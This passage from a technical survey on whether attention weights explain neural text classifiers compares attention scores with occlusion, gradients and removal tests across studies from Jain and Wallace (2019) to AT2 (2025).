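| IMDB | whether a whole film review is favourable | 179 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets | whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug | 20 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | world or business news | 36 | 0.32–0.35 |
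| Diabetes | whether a hospital summary has the code for diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anaemia | acute or chronic | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | which name completes a question about an article | 761 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1, 2 and 3 | the answer to a question that needs one, two or three facts | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
| SNLI | how two sentences relate | 14 | 0.43–0.44 |

Even at the highest mean correlation, 0.44, the two scores disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs. The correlation also varied widely between inputs. On SST its standard deviation was about 0.2, and it was statistically significant for only 47% of the sentences. It was significant for every hospital summary, but Jain and Wallace attribute this mainly to length, since a long document has enough words for even a weak correlation to be significant. The low figure for bAbI 2 comes from a model that answered only 48%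 of its questions correctly.

Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so the vectors it passes to the attention layer contain no information from neighbouring words. The correlation between its attention weights and leave-one-out scores was higher than the recurrent encoder's by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder's problem comes from computing attention from contextualised vectors and then presenting the weights as if they belonged to the original words. The averaging encoder classified texts about as well as the recurrent one but was much worse at answering questions, so it can't always replace it.

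They also measured each word's importance by the size of the gradient, holding the attention weights fixed. Occlusion lets those weights readjust after a word is removed, which could well have made leave-one-out scores disagree with the gradients. In the recurrent models, leave-one-out scores still correlated more closely with gradients than with attention weights, by over 0.2 on average. SNLI was the only exception.

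Jain and Wallace report better agreement where a few telltale words indicate the positive class, as in the tweets and the diabetes summaries. Their occlusion results support this for the tweets but not for the diabetes summaries. Mean tau was 0.40 for tweets that mention a drug reaction and 0.29 for the others, but for diabetes it was lower in the positive class (0.38) than in the negative one (0.44).

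### Noise from unimportant words

A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, and in a long text most pairs contain two words that hardly matter. Suppose a review has 100 words and only five of them affect the prediction. Attention and occlusion both put these five at the top in the same order, and rank the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,465 contain two unimportant words and contribute nothing to tau on average. Both measures order the other 485 pairs the same way, so tau is about 0.10, even though the measures agree perfectly about the words that matter.

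Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from unimportant words can weaken the correlation between attention and occlusion, but they give two reasons why it can't fully explain the low correlation. The noise should also weaken the correlation between occlusion and gradients, yet that correlation was clearly higher. It should weaken the correlations for the averaging encoder too, but those were also higher.

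These replies make it unlikely that tau was low only because of how it is calculated, but they don't show where in the ranking the disagreement lies. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree even on tiny effects. With the averaging encoder, neutral words all have roughly the same vote, so under the single-layer formula the size of their leave-one-out scores rises with their attention weights. Unimportant words could therefore have raised the correlation in both comparisons. Jain and Wallace concede that attention and occlusion may still agree on the few top-ranked words, but found it hard to decide how many words to count and how to correlate two lists containing different words.

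Even two versions of occlusion can agree only moderately. On film reviews, Harbecke and Alt found a mean correlation of 0.52 between scores from replacing words with a language model's substitutes and scores from deleting them. If we treat that as a Pearson correlation between normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a tau of about 0.35, slightly above the 0.33 to 0.34 that Jain and Wallace found between attention and occlusion on SST. This shows that perfect agreement with occlusion is an unrealistic standard for either attention or a second version of occlusion, but the models differ and the conversion is too rough to show that the two are equally good.

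### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, keeping its contextualised vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a very large weight. The positive class of the diabetes task was again an exception, since shuffling often changed the prediction considerably.

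In a more demanding test, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put no weight on the same words. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In a review containing the words "what a waste of time", the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01 for being favourable. The score was still 0.01 when most of the attention was moved to "was". Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the score, so a heatmap of either set of weights would mislead.

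The conclusion holds for a reader who takes the heatmap as proof that attention to "waste" produced the prediction. It doesn't establish whether the model depends on the word "waste", because nobody removed it. If a recurrent encoder has spread information about the reviewer's annoyance across the whole text, the vectors for "waste" and "was" may both favour an unfavourable rating. Attention can then move between them without changing the prediction, whereas deleting "waste" from the text would change both vectors.

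### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation results convincing but criticize the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. They point out that a trained component computes the attention weights, and that the layers around it learned to work with them. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this component and found new ones separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide one explanation among several, in which case finding another doesn't make the original false.

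Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments with the recurrent model on binary tasks. To test whether the models needed attention, they fixed every attention weight to the same value and retrained. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both data sets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This affects the correlations, because 20 Newsgroups had produced the lowest one. On the four data sets they kept, Jain and Wallace's mean correlations range from 0.30 to 0.44, which is still modest.

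Next, they trained the same model from eight random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely for negative cases in the diabetes task. A large distance between original and adversarial weights is therefore less remarkable for those cases.

The third experiment tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word without its context and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. In the fourth experiment, they trained a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the original's outputs on all texts while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They also used the adversary's weights in the simple network. The table gives the F1 scores.

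| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
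| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights usually made it much worse. Anaemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to an uneven split between the classes, a few words that strongly indicate the class, and an adversary whose weights stayed closer to the originals.

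The adversaries were still about as accurate as the original model. Their outputs differed from its outputs by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the mean divergence in attention was 0.41 to 0.51. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirm that very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions, and warn against treating attention as the only faithful account of a model. They also find that searching for separate weights for each text had greatly exaggerated the effect, except on SST, where the divergence could rise almost to the maximum with hardly any change in the outputs.

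The simple network's results are good evidence that learned attention weights pick out words that are informative for the task, but a word can be informative without the recurrent network depending on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also did not compute leave-one-out scores for the adversaries. If an adversary's scores matched the original model's, we would know that two networks can depend on the same words while attending to different ones. If the scores changed along with the weights, that would be evidence in favour of attention.

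*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, by Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), covers tasks in which adding attention to a recurrent network raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, by 0.08 to 0.13. The mean tau between attention and gradients was still only 0.24 to 0.49, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for an encoder that handles each word separately. Agreement can therefore be weak even in models that benefit from attention. However, the baseline was a network with no attention layer, which is easier to beat than one with equal attention weights, and Jain and colleagues didn't measure occlusion.

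### Raw attention, rollout and flow in a small transformer

With a transformer, the correlation also depends on how we combine its many attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema compared three ways of combining them in their six-layer verb model. They replaced each token with the unknown-word token and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these changes and the attention from the added marker, whose vector the model uses to make its prediction, and averaged the correlations over 2,000 sentences.

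| Attention score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw weights of the last layer, which are commonly used, have a correlation of 0.29 with occlusion. Rollout, which combines them with the weights of the layers below, has a correlation of 0.71. For raw weights in the middle layers, the correlations are near zero with standard deviations of about 0.5, so these weights agree with occlusion in some sentences and contradict it in others.

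The raw weights of the first layer correlate with occlusion about as well as rollout over all six layers. In the first layer, each vector still represents mainly its own word, so a weight on a position is close to a weight on a word. If the correlations include the marker itself, the correction for the residual connection explains why rollout starts low. The correction halves all the other weights in the marker's row and adds 0.5 to the marker's own. The words keep their ranking relative to one another, but the marker moves to the top, and in a short sentence one misplaced token can lower the correlation considerably.

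The task also suits attention because a single noun, the subject, usually decides the answer, and few other words can compensate when occlusion removes it. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a film-review classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but there they compared the attention scores only with gradients, on 100 sentences. The correlations were all between 0.08 and 0.14, and those for rollout and flow were only slightly higher than those for raw weights.

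*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the evaluation for using no measure of relevance that is independent of the network, and for comparing rollout and flow only with raw attention. Independence matters when we want to know whether an explanation picks out the right object in a picture, but a measure taken from the network itself is appropriate when we want to know which words the network depends on. The narrow comparison is a more serious problem, because a correlation of 0.71 means little until we know what other methods achieve.

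### Rollout and relevance propagation in BERT

In a 2025 study, You and colleagues compared leave-one-out occlusion with four faster methods on two BERT classifiers for film reviews. They hid one token at a time by blocking attention to it and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation between these leave-one-out scores and the scores from each faster method. The four methods include attention rollout and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

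The other two are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. In an attention layer, AttnLRP sends half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half on through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

You et al. also ran a removal test. They removed tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and summarised how high the output stayed. A good ranking gives a high figure when the least relevant tokens are removed first and a low figure when the most relevant are, so the difference between the two is large.

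| Data | Method | Correlation with occlusion | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Occlusion | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
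| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

Rollout's correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 are far below the 0.71 for Abnar and Zuidema's verb model. BERT has twice as many layers, and several words usually contribute to the answer in its task. You et al. also correlated the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and their definition of leave-one-out keeps its sign, which rollout can't reproduce. Their printed formula for rollout also omits the correction for residual connections. These differences in measurement make it hard to say how much of the drop comes from BERT.

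These figures are for rollout, so we can't infer from them how well raw attention weights would correlate with occlusion. In the verb model, raw weights did about as well as rollout in the first layer but far worse in most others. Some of BERT's individual heads may also correlate with occlusion much more strongly than all the heads combined.

CP-LRP correlated most strongly with occlusion on SST, although it ignores how removing a token would change attention. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its linear approximation of the softmax around the current inputs, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole token. When they applied CP-LRP's rule only in layers 7 to 12 and AttnLRP's in the rest, the correlation on SST rose to 0.55, higher than with either method alone. On IMDB, the best mixture reached only 0.30, with CP-LRP's rule applied in the first seven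 to nine layers instead.

In the removal test, occlusion clearly beat rollout on both data sets but did worse than relevance propagation, slightly on SST and by a wide margin on IMDB. For IMDB, You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 tokens, while occlusion had scored each token alone. In a long review that repeats its opinion, many single tokens score close to zero, and these scores poorly predict the effect of removing whole blocks.

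On SST, CP-LRP agreed with occlusion more than twice as well as AttnLRP did, but it scored slightly lower in the removal test. A method can therefore agree more closely with leave-one-out scores without ranking tokens better for removal, though correlation studies tend to equate the two.

### Language models since 2025

Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in models that read from left to right, and advised correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. *RIFT* (2026) reports that this bias is severe in current language models. In Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. A ranking that is the same for every text contains no information about which words the answer depends on. In Llama the bias was weaker but still strong, with Spearman correlations of −0.67 to −0.55 between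 a token's flow score and its closeness to the answer.

*RIFT* measures a token's influence by replacing it with a random token and recording the effect on the answer. The shortest-path search it proposes predicted these effects better than attention rollout, attention flow or the token's distance from the answer in every planned comparison. Its mean Spearman correlation was higher by 0.23 to 0.88, on 576 prompts from four models.

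*RIFT* also provides a benchmark that older studies lacked, which is the agreement between two measurements of the same token's effect. These don't correlate perfectly, because each uses a different random replacement for the token. The shortest-path scores reached 77% to 96% of this agreement. A correlation is much easier to judge as a share of this limit, and it would be worth reporting results for rollout and flow the same way in models like BERT.

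Attention weights can still contain information when a fixed way of combining them, such as flow, fails. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network on the attention that each token in a model's written reasoning receives from later tokens, with a separate number for every head. The network predicted the likelihood that remained after that token was deleted, in a procedure that deletes tokens one by one. It was trained on 200 school mathematics problems solved by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and on 1,000 new problems its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true values.

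This correlation of 0.88 is far higher than any reported above between occlusion and raw weights or rollout, which suggests that averaging over heads discards much of the information in the weights. But the comparison isn't quite fair. The likelihood after a deletion also depends on how much text the procedure has already removed, so part of the 0.88 may come from predicting when a token is removed. The small network also learned from measured deletions, so it is a fast approximation to occlusion that requires running occlusion first.

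### Occlusion as the yardstick

All of these studies judge attention by its agreement with another score. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this makes sense by correlating attention and five other explanation methods with one another. The five were LIME, integrated gradients and three related methods, but not leave-one-out. Attention was measured by raw weights in the recurrent classifier from Jain and Wallace's study and by attention rollout in DistilBERT.

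In the recurrent model, the mean tau among the five methods was 0.43, against 0.18 between them and attention, so attention looked like the odd one out. In DistilBERT, the five methods agreed with each other at only 0.11 and with rollout at 0.17. By the reasoning of a correlation study, at most one of the methods could then be close to correct, and nothing in the figures tells us which. (Both means leave out pairs of methods that are near copies of each other.)

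Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating explanations by agreement unless they know the correct ranking in advance. They argue that a ranking captures only part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it isn't clear which should rank first. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) repeats the advice against using rank correlation as a ready-made test of attention. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the dispute in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and likewise notes that such tests assume one of the methods is nearly ideal.

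The objection is weaker for occlusion than for LIME or integrated gradients, because a leave-one-out score directly measures the effect of one change to the input. If a user wants to know how removing a particular word would change the output, and an attention weight conflicts with the score, the weight is wrong. The objection applies fully when we treat the score as a general measure of dependence. Jain and Wallace say that they don't regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

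One way to make the yardstick less one-sided is to remove sets of features. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a measure called the linear datamodeling score. It draws several random sets of sources, such as sentences, predicts the effect of removing each set by adding up the scores of its members, and correlates the predictions with the measured effects:

$$\rho\Big(\text{effect of removing } S_k,\ \ \sum_{i \in S_k} \text{score}_i\Big)$$

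Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation over the sets $S_1, S_2, \ldots$. Occlusion can do badly on this measure when sources are redundant. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone has little effect, so both score near zero. Those scores then predict almost no effect from removing both, even though that removes the fact entirely.

Attention and occlusion can correlate poorly for different reasons. Occlusion may have given a low score to a word that matters but occurs twice, such as "wonderful", or most of the attention may have gone to a full stop that contributes almost nothing. Removing one word at a time can't distinguish these cases, so we have to delete both occurrences of "wonderful" together and see whether the prediction changes.

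## Tests that remove the top-ranked features

A removal test deletes features cumulatively, in the order an explanation ranks them, and records how the classifier's output changes. The output should change faster under a good ranking than under a bad one. We can use this test on any method that ranks features, without assuming that one of the methods is correct.

### The drop in output and what survives

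ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two measures that have become standard. Let $R$ be the set of top-ranked features, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them, and $x_R$ the input with everything else removed. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's output when the top-ranked features are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

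In the earlier "not bad" example, the classifier's probability of a favourable text was 0.75 for the whole phrase, 0.05 for "bad" alone and 0.40 for "not" alone. An explanation that ranks "not" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. One that ranks "bad" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.70. Ranking "not" first is better on both measures.

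Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when features are redundant. If the output is the larger of two inputs that both equal 1, an explanation that includes only the first input has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that input alone keeps the output at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value here, because removing the first input leaves the output at 1.

Sufficiency also requires removing most of the input, so strange inputs are more likely to distort it. Feng and colleagues reduced a question about Tesla to the word "did" and the model became more confident of its answer, so sufficiency would rate "did" as an excellent explanation.

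Other tests count how many features we have to remove before the predicted class changes. This change, called a decision flip, is easy to interpret, but a fall in the class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 does not produce one, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. For language models, researchers often use the top-$k$ drop, which is comprehensiveness measured in log-probability with a fixed number $k$ of features removed.

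### Why the test partly favours occlusion

If $R$ contains one feature, comprehensiveness is that feature's leave-one-out score. Occlusion ranks the feature that causes the largest drop first, so no other ranking can beat it at $k = 1$ as long as the test uses the same replacement value and output scale as occlusion. A higher score for occlusion than for attention at $k = 1$ therefore follows from the definitions.

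The guarantee no longer holds when we remove two or more features. Suppose a review has a 0.90 probability of being favourable. Removing "funny" alone lowers it by 0.06, "cast" by 0.05, "superb" by 0.02 and "wonderful" by 0.01. Occlusion ranks "funny" and "cast" highest, and removing both lowers the probability by 0.12. But "superb" and "wonderful" can substitute for each other, so removing both lowers it by 0.50. In tests on BERT by You and colleagues, relevance propagation performed much better than occlusion when whole blocks of tokens were removed.

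The results also depend on the replacement value. A method does better when the test removes words the same way the method does, as Pham and colleagues found with language-model substitutes. Repeating the test with a replacement that neither method uses would make the comparison fairer.

Attention weights have no sign, which puts them at a particular disadvantage in tests that reward a fall in the output. Such a test penalises a ranking that places "slow" above most other words in "slow but wonderful", although the classifier does respond to the word. The penalty is reasonable if we want the evidence for the prediction, but a test for features that affect the output in either direction should measure the absolute change.

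### Removing items at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, designed a removal test that takes place inside the model. They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on five- or ten-point scales. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer to combine the words of each sentence into a vector and another to combine the sentence vectors. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model.

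In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith left the input words unchanged. To remove an item, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted average passed to that layer would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

The earlier single-layer formula describes this operation. It gives an item's leave-one-out score in terms of its attention weight $a_i$ and the distance of its vote $u_i$ from the output $f$. The formula assumes that removing an item leaves the other votes unchanged, which is exactly true here for each class's logit because the encoder doesn't run again. The test is therefore less demanding than Jain and Wallace's. It measures whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer receives, not whether those vectors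 still represent the original words.

Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the item with the most attention to the effect of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the most-attended item nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights and the effects differed only slightly. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, removing either item often had almost the same effect.

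Decision flips were rare. In the hierarchical recurrent models, the predicted class stayed the same in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the data set, whether the most-attended sentence or a random one was removed. In another 7.6% to 12.2%, only removing the most-attended sentence changed the class. The texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, so a single sentence was often a substantial part of the text. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often signal the same topic and that any one of them is enough. If so, flips were rare partly because of this redundancy, and occluding single sentences would also give low scores.

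### How quickly each ranking changes the decision

Because evidence can be spread over several items, Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. Ideally, they would have compared the removed items with the smallest set that can change the decision, but finding this set requires testing every possible subset. They instead compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of gradient and attention weight. If another ranking regularly changes the decision with fewer removals, then removing items by attention weight does not reliably give the smallest set.

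In the single-layer formula with two classes, the log-odds are $\sum_i a_i u_i$ plus a constant, so their derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $u_i$. Ranking by gradient therefore uses only the items' votes, $u_i$, while ranking by attention uses only their weights, $a_i$. The product $a_i u_i$ uses both, and estimates how much the log-odds would change if we set that item's weight to zero without rescaling the others. It is close to a leave-one-out score for an internal vector.

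In the following invented example, the log-odds are 0.37 in favour of the predicted class, and the decision changes when they fall below zero.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Vote | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.15 | −4 | −0.60 |
| E | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

If we remove features in order of attention, A and B go first without lowering the log-odds, and the decision changes only when we also remove C. In order of votes, E goes first, but its attention weight is so small that the log-odds stay positive at 0.18, and the decision changes when we also remove C. The product of attention and vote ranks C first, and removing C alone changes the decision by bringing the log-odds to −0.29.

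The real models behaved similarly. In each of the sixteen whose encoder mixes information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of those sixteen, it needed fewer for more than half of the test texts. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. Attention usually beat random order, so the weights contained some information about importance.

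When only one item was removed, the item with the highest product of attention weight and gradient flipped the decision more often than the most-attended item in all 24 models, including those without an encoder. The product was also a better guide than the gradient alone to the single most important item. In 14 models, the item with the highest gradient flipped the decision less often than the most-attended item. Serrano and Smith infer that the gradient's advantage comes from cases that need several removals. This fits the example, where the largest vote belonged to a sentence with hardly any weight.

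The comparison isn't entirely fair to attention as a measure of influence in general, since the gradient ranking takes into account which class each item supports. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that the highest weights might identify items that push towards any class, and that their test wouldn't credit attention for this. They also didn't test a ranking by exact leave-one-out scores. The success of the product is indirect evidence for occlusion, qualified by the fact that the test itself sets attention weights to zero.

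### What the encoder changes

All the rankings often needed many removals. For several combinations of model and ranking, half the texts kept their original class until nearly every item was gone. (These figures leave out texts whose class didn't change even when a vector of zeros replaced the whole attention output.)

The number of removals needed depended heavily on the encoder. Models with a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across an entire text, needed the most. Models with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with the two words on either side, needed far fewer, and models without an encoder needed the fewest. In models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, but the product of the two was still often the best.

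Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors. Redundancy can therefore arise inside a model even if the text contains none. A review's rating may depend on one word, but removing that word's vector changes nothing if fifty others contain the same information. Deleting the word from the input would remove the information from all of them. So the fact that decisions flipped only after many vectors were removed doesn't show that the models depended on hundreds of words.

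These 2019 results are for recurrent and convolutional classifiers. Serrano and Smith point out that models with several attention heads may behave differently. They also say that decision flips are too crude a measure for tasks such as language modelling, where almost any change might alter the next word.

### Training an encoder with more varied vectors

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tried to remove this internal redundancy. They first measured how similar the contextualised vectors in a text are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

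$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

This measure of how closely the vectors align is 1 if they all point in the same direction. In ordinary recurrent networks, it averaged between 0.43 and 0.77 on the data sets tested. If the vectors all lie in a narrow cone, any weighted average of them does too, so quite different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. In the single-layer formula, similar vectors tend to have similar votes, and $u_i - f$ is then small whatever the weight.

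Mohankumar and colleagues changed the encoder in two ways. In the "orthogonal" version, they subtract from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the previous ones. In the "diversity" version, they keep the network's structure unchanged but add conicity to the training loss. The table shows some results for the diversity version. The table's last column gives the accuracy of a network that processes each word separately.

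| Data set | Ordinary: accuracy (conicity) | Diversity: accuracy (conicity) | Separate words: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% (0.68) | 80.0% (0.20) | 80.1% |
| IMDB | 89.5% (0.69) | 88.5% (0.08) | 88.3% |
| Yelp | 95.6% (0.53) | 95.4% (0.06) | 92.9% |
| bAbI 1 | 99.1% (0.56) | 100.0% (0.07) | 42.0% |
| CNN | 63.1% (0.45) | 58.2% (0.06) | 37.4% |

The diversity version mostly matched the ordinary network. It scored almost five points lower on CNN, but still answered questions far better than the network without context.

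Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated Serrano and Smith's removal test, with random order as the only comparison. On several data sets, the ordinary network kept its decision until a large fraction of the vectors was removed, whereas both new versions changed theirs much sooner. The gap was smaller on tasks that depend on the whole text, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. It was also smaller in question answering, where the ordinary network already attended to the words of the answer and changed its decision quickly when they were removed.

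In another experiment, which resembles the sufficiency measure, a separately trained program selected a small set of words from each text that let the classifier predict almost as accurately as it did from the full text. On SST, these words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary network and 62% in the diversity version, even though the selected sets were smaller for the diversity version. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary network, compared with 3.1% in the diversity version.

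This is good evidence that similar vectors are one reason attention fails removal tests, because changing their similarity changed the result. The remedy doesn't help explain an existing classifier, since it requires training a different one. Two vectors can also point in different directions and still both contain information from the same word. The test concerns the vectors at the attention layer, so a quick decision flip doesn't establish that deleting the corresponding words would have the same effect.

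### Retraining after removal

Removing many features makes inputs even less like the training data than removing one does. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that avoids this problem, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

Experimenters score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the same top-ranked fraction in each with an uninformative value, and train a new network on the altered training images. They then measure how far the new network's accuracy falls on the altered test images. Because the network was trained on images altered in the same way, the replacement is no longer unfamiliar. As a control, they repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that several widely used gradient-based methods did no better than random choice.

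ROAR, like leave-one-covariate-out, measures how much information about the class is left in the data, not what the original classifier used. Li and colleagues' first network depended heavily on the 31st number of its word vectors, but retraining made up for its loss, so a method that correctly identified that number would score no better on a retraining test for having done so.

Madsen and colleagues (2021) address part of the redundancy problem by repeatedly masking the tokens that appear important, retraining the model, and scoring each token's importance to the new model. Each round can reveal features that the model relies on once earlier ones are masked, but the later scores apply to models that differ more and more from the first.

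Retraining can also let a network learn the class from the pattern of removed pixels. If an accurate explanation marks all the pixels of a bird, replacing them with grey leaves a bird-shaped patch that a new network can learn to recognise. A less accurate explanation would leave a less informative shape and might then appear better.

Hase and colleagues trained one model on both intact and shortened texts, which is a compromise. It lets researchers test all rankings on the same model, one already trained on texts with missing tokens.

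### ContextCite and random removals

Retraining large language models is impractical, so tests on them usually remove parts of the prompt and measure the probability of the original answer. ContextCite, published by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, uses such measurements to compute the scores themselves. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), it removes each source, such as a sentence, with probability one half and records the answer's probability, doing this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sources remained, and each source's coefficient is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, so it can work with fewer runs than there are sources.

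These scores measure something different from leave-one-out scores. If we fitted the linear model by ordinary least squares to all possible sets of sources, the coefficient of source $i$ would be

$$w_i = \text{average output with } i \text{ kept} - \text{average output with } i \text{ removed}.$$

Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the output is 1 if at least one remains and 0 otherwise. When the first sentence is kept, the output is always 1. When it is removed, the output is 1 only if the second is kept, which happens half of the time, so each sentence scores 0.5. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Random removal therefore detects the redundant pair, but its scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. Each copy scores 0.25 when there are three and less than 0.01 when there are eight.

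Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried averaging attention weights over all heads. The results were close to those of their own method for some models and much worse for others. The AttriBoT experiments showed a similar difference between Qwen and Llama.

### AT2: learning which heads to use

The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, AT2, keeps the attention weights but drops the assumption that every head is equally informative. For each source $i$ and each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it adds up the attention that the head gives to the source's tokens and averages this sum over the tokens of the answer. If $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the result, the score of the source is

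$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i),$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head. AT2 finds the coefficients as follows:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the language model answer them.
2. For each prompt, draw 32 random sets of sources to remove. Block all attention to those sources, and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
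4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the measured probabilities.

After that, scoring the sources of a new prompt requires no removals. The plain average is the special case in which all coefficients are equal, and training starts there. Any improvement over the average therefore comes entirely from giving heads different coefficients.

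This can help when, for example, a document has three sentences and the answer depends on the third, and one head finds that sentence while another always attends to the beginning of the text.

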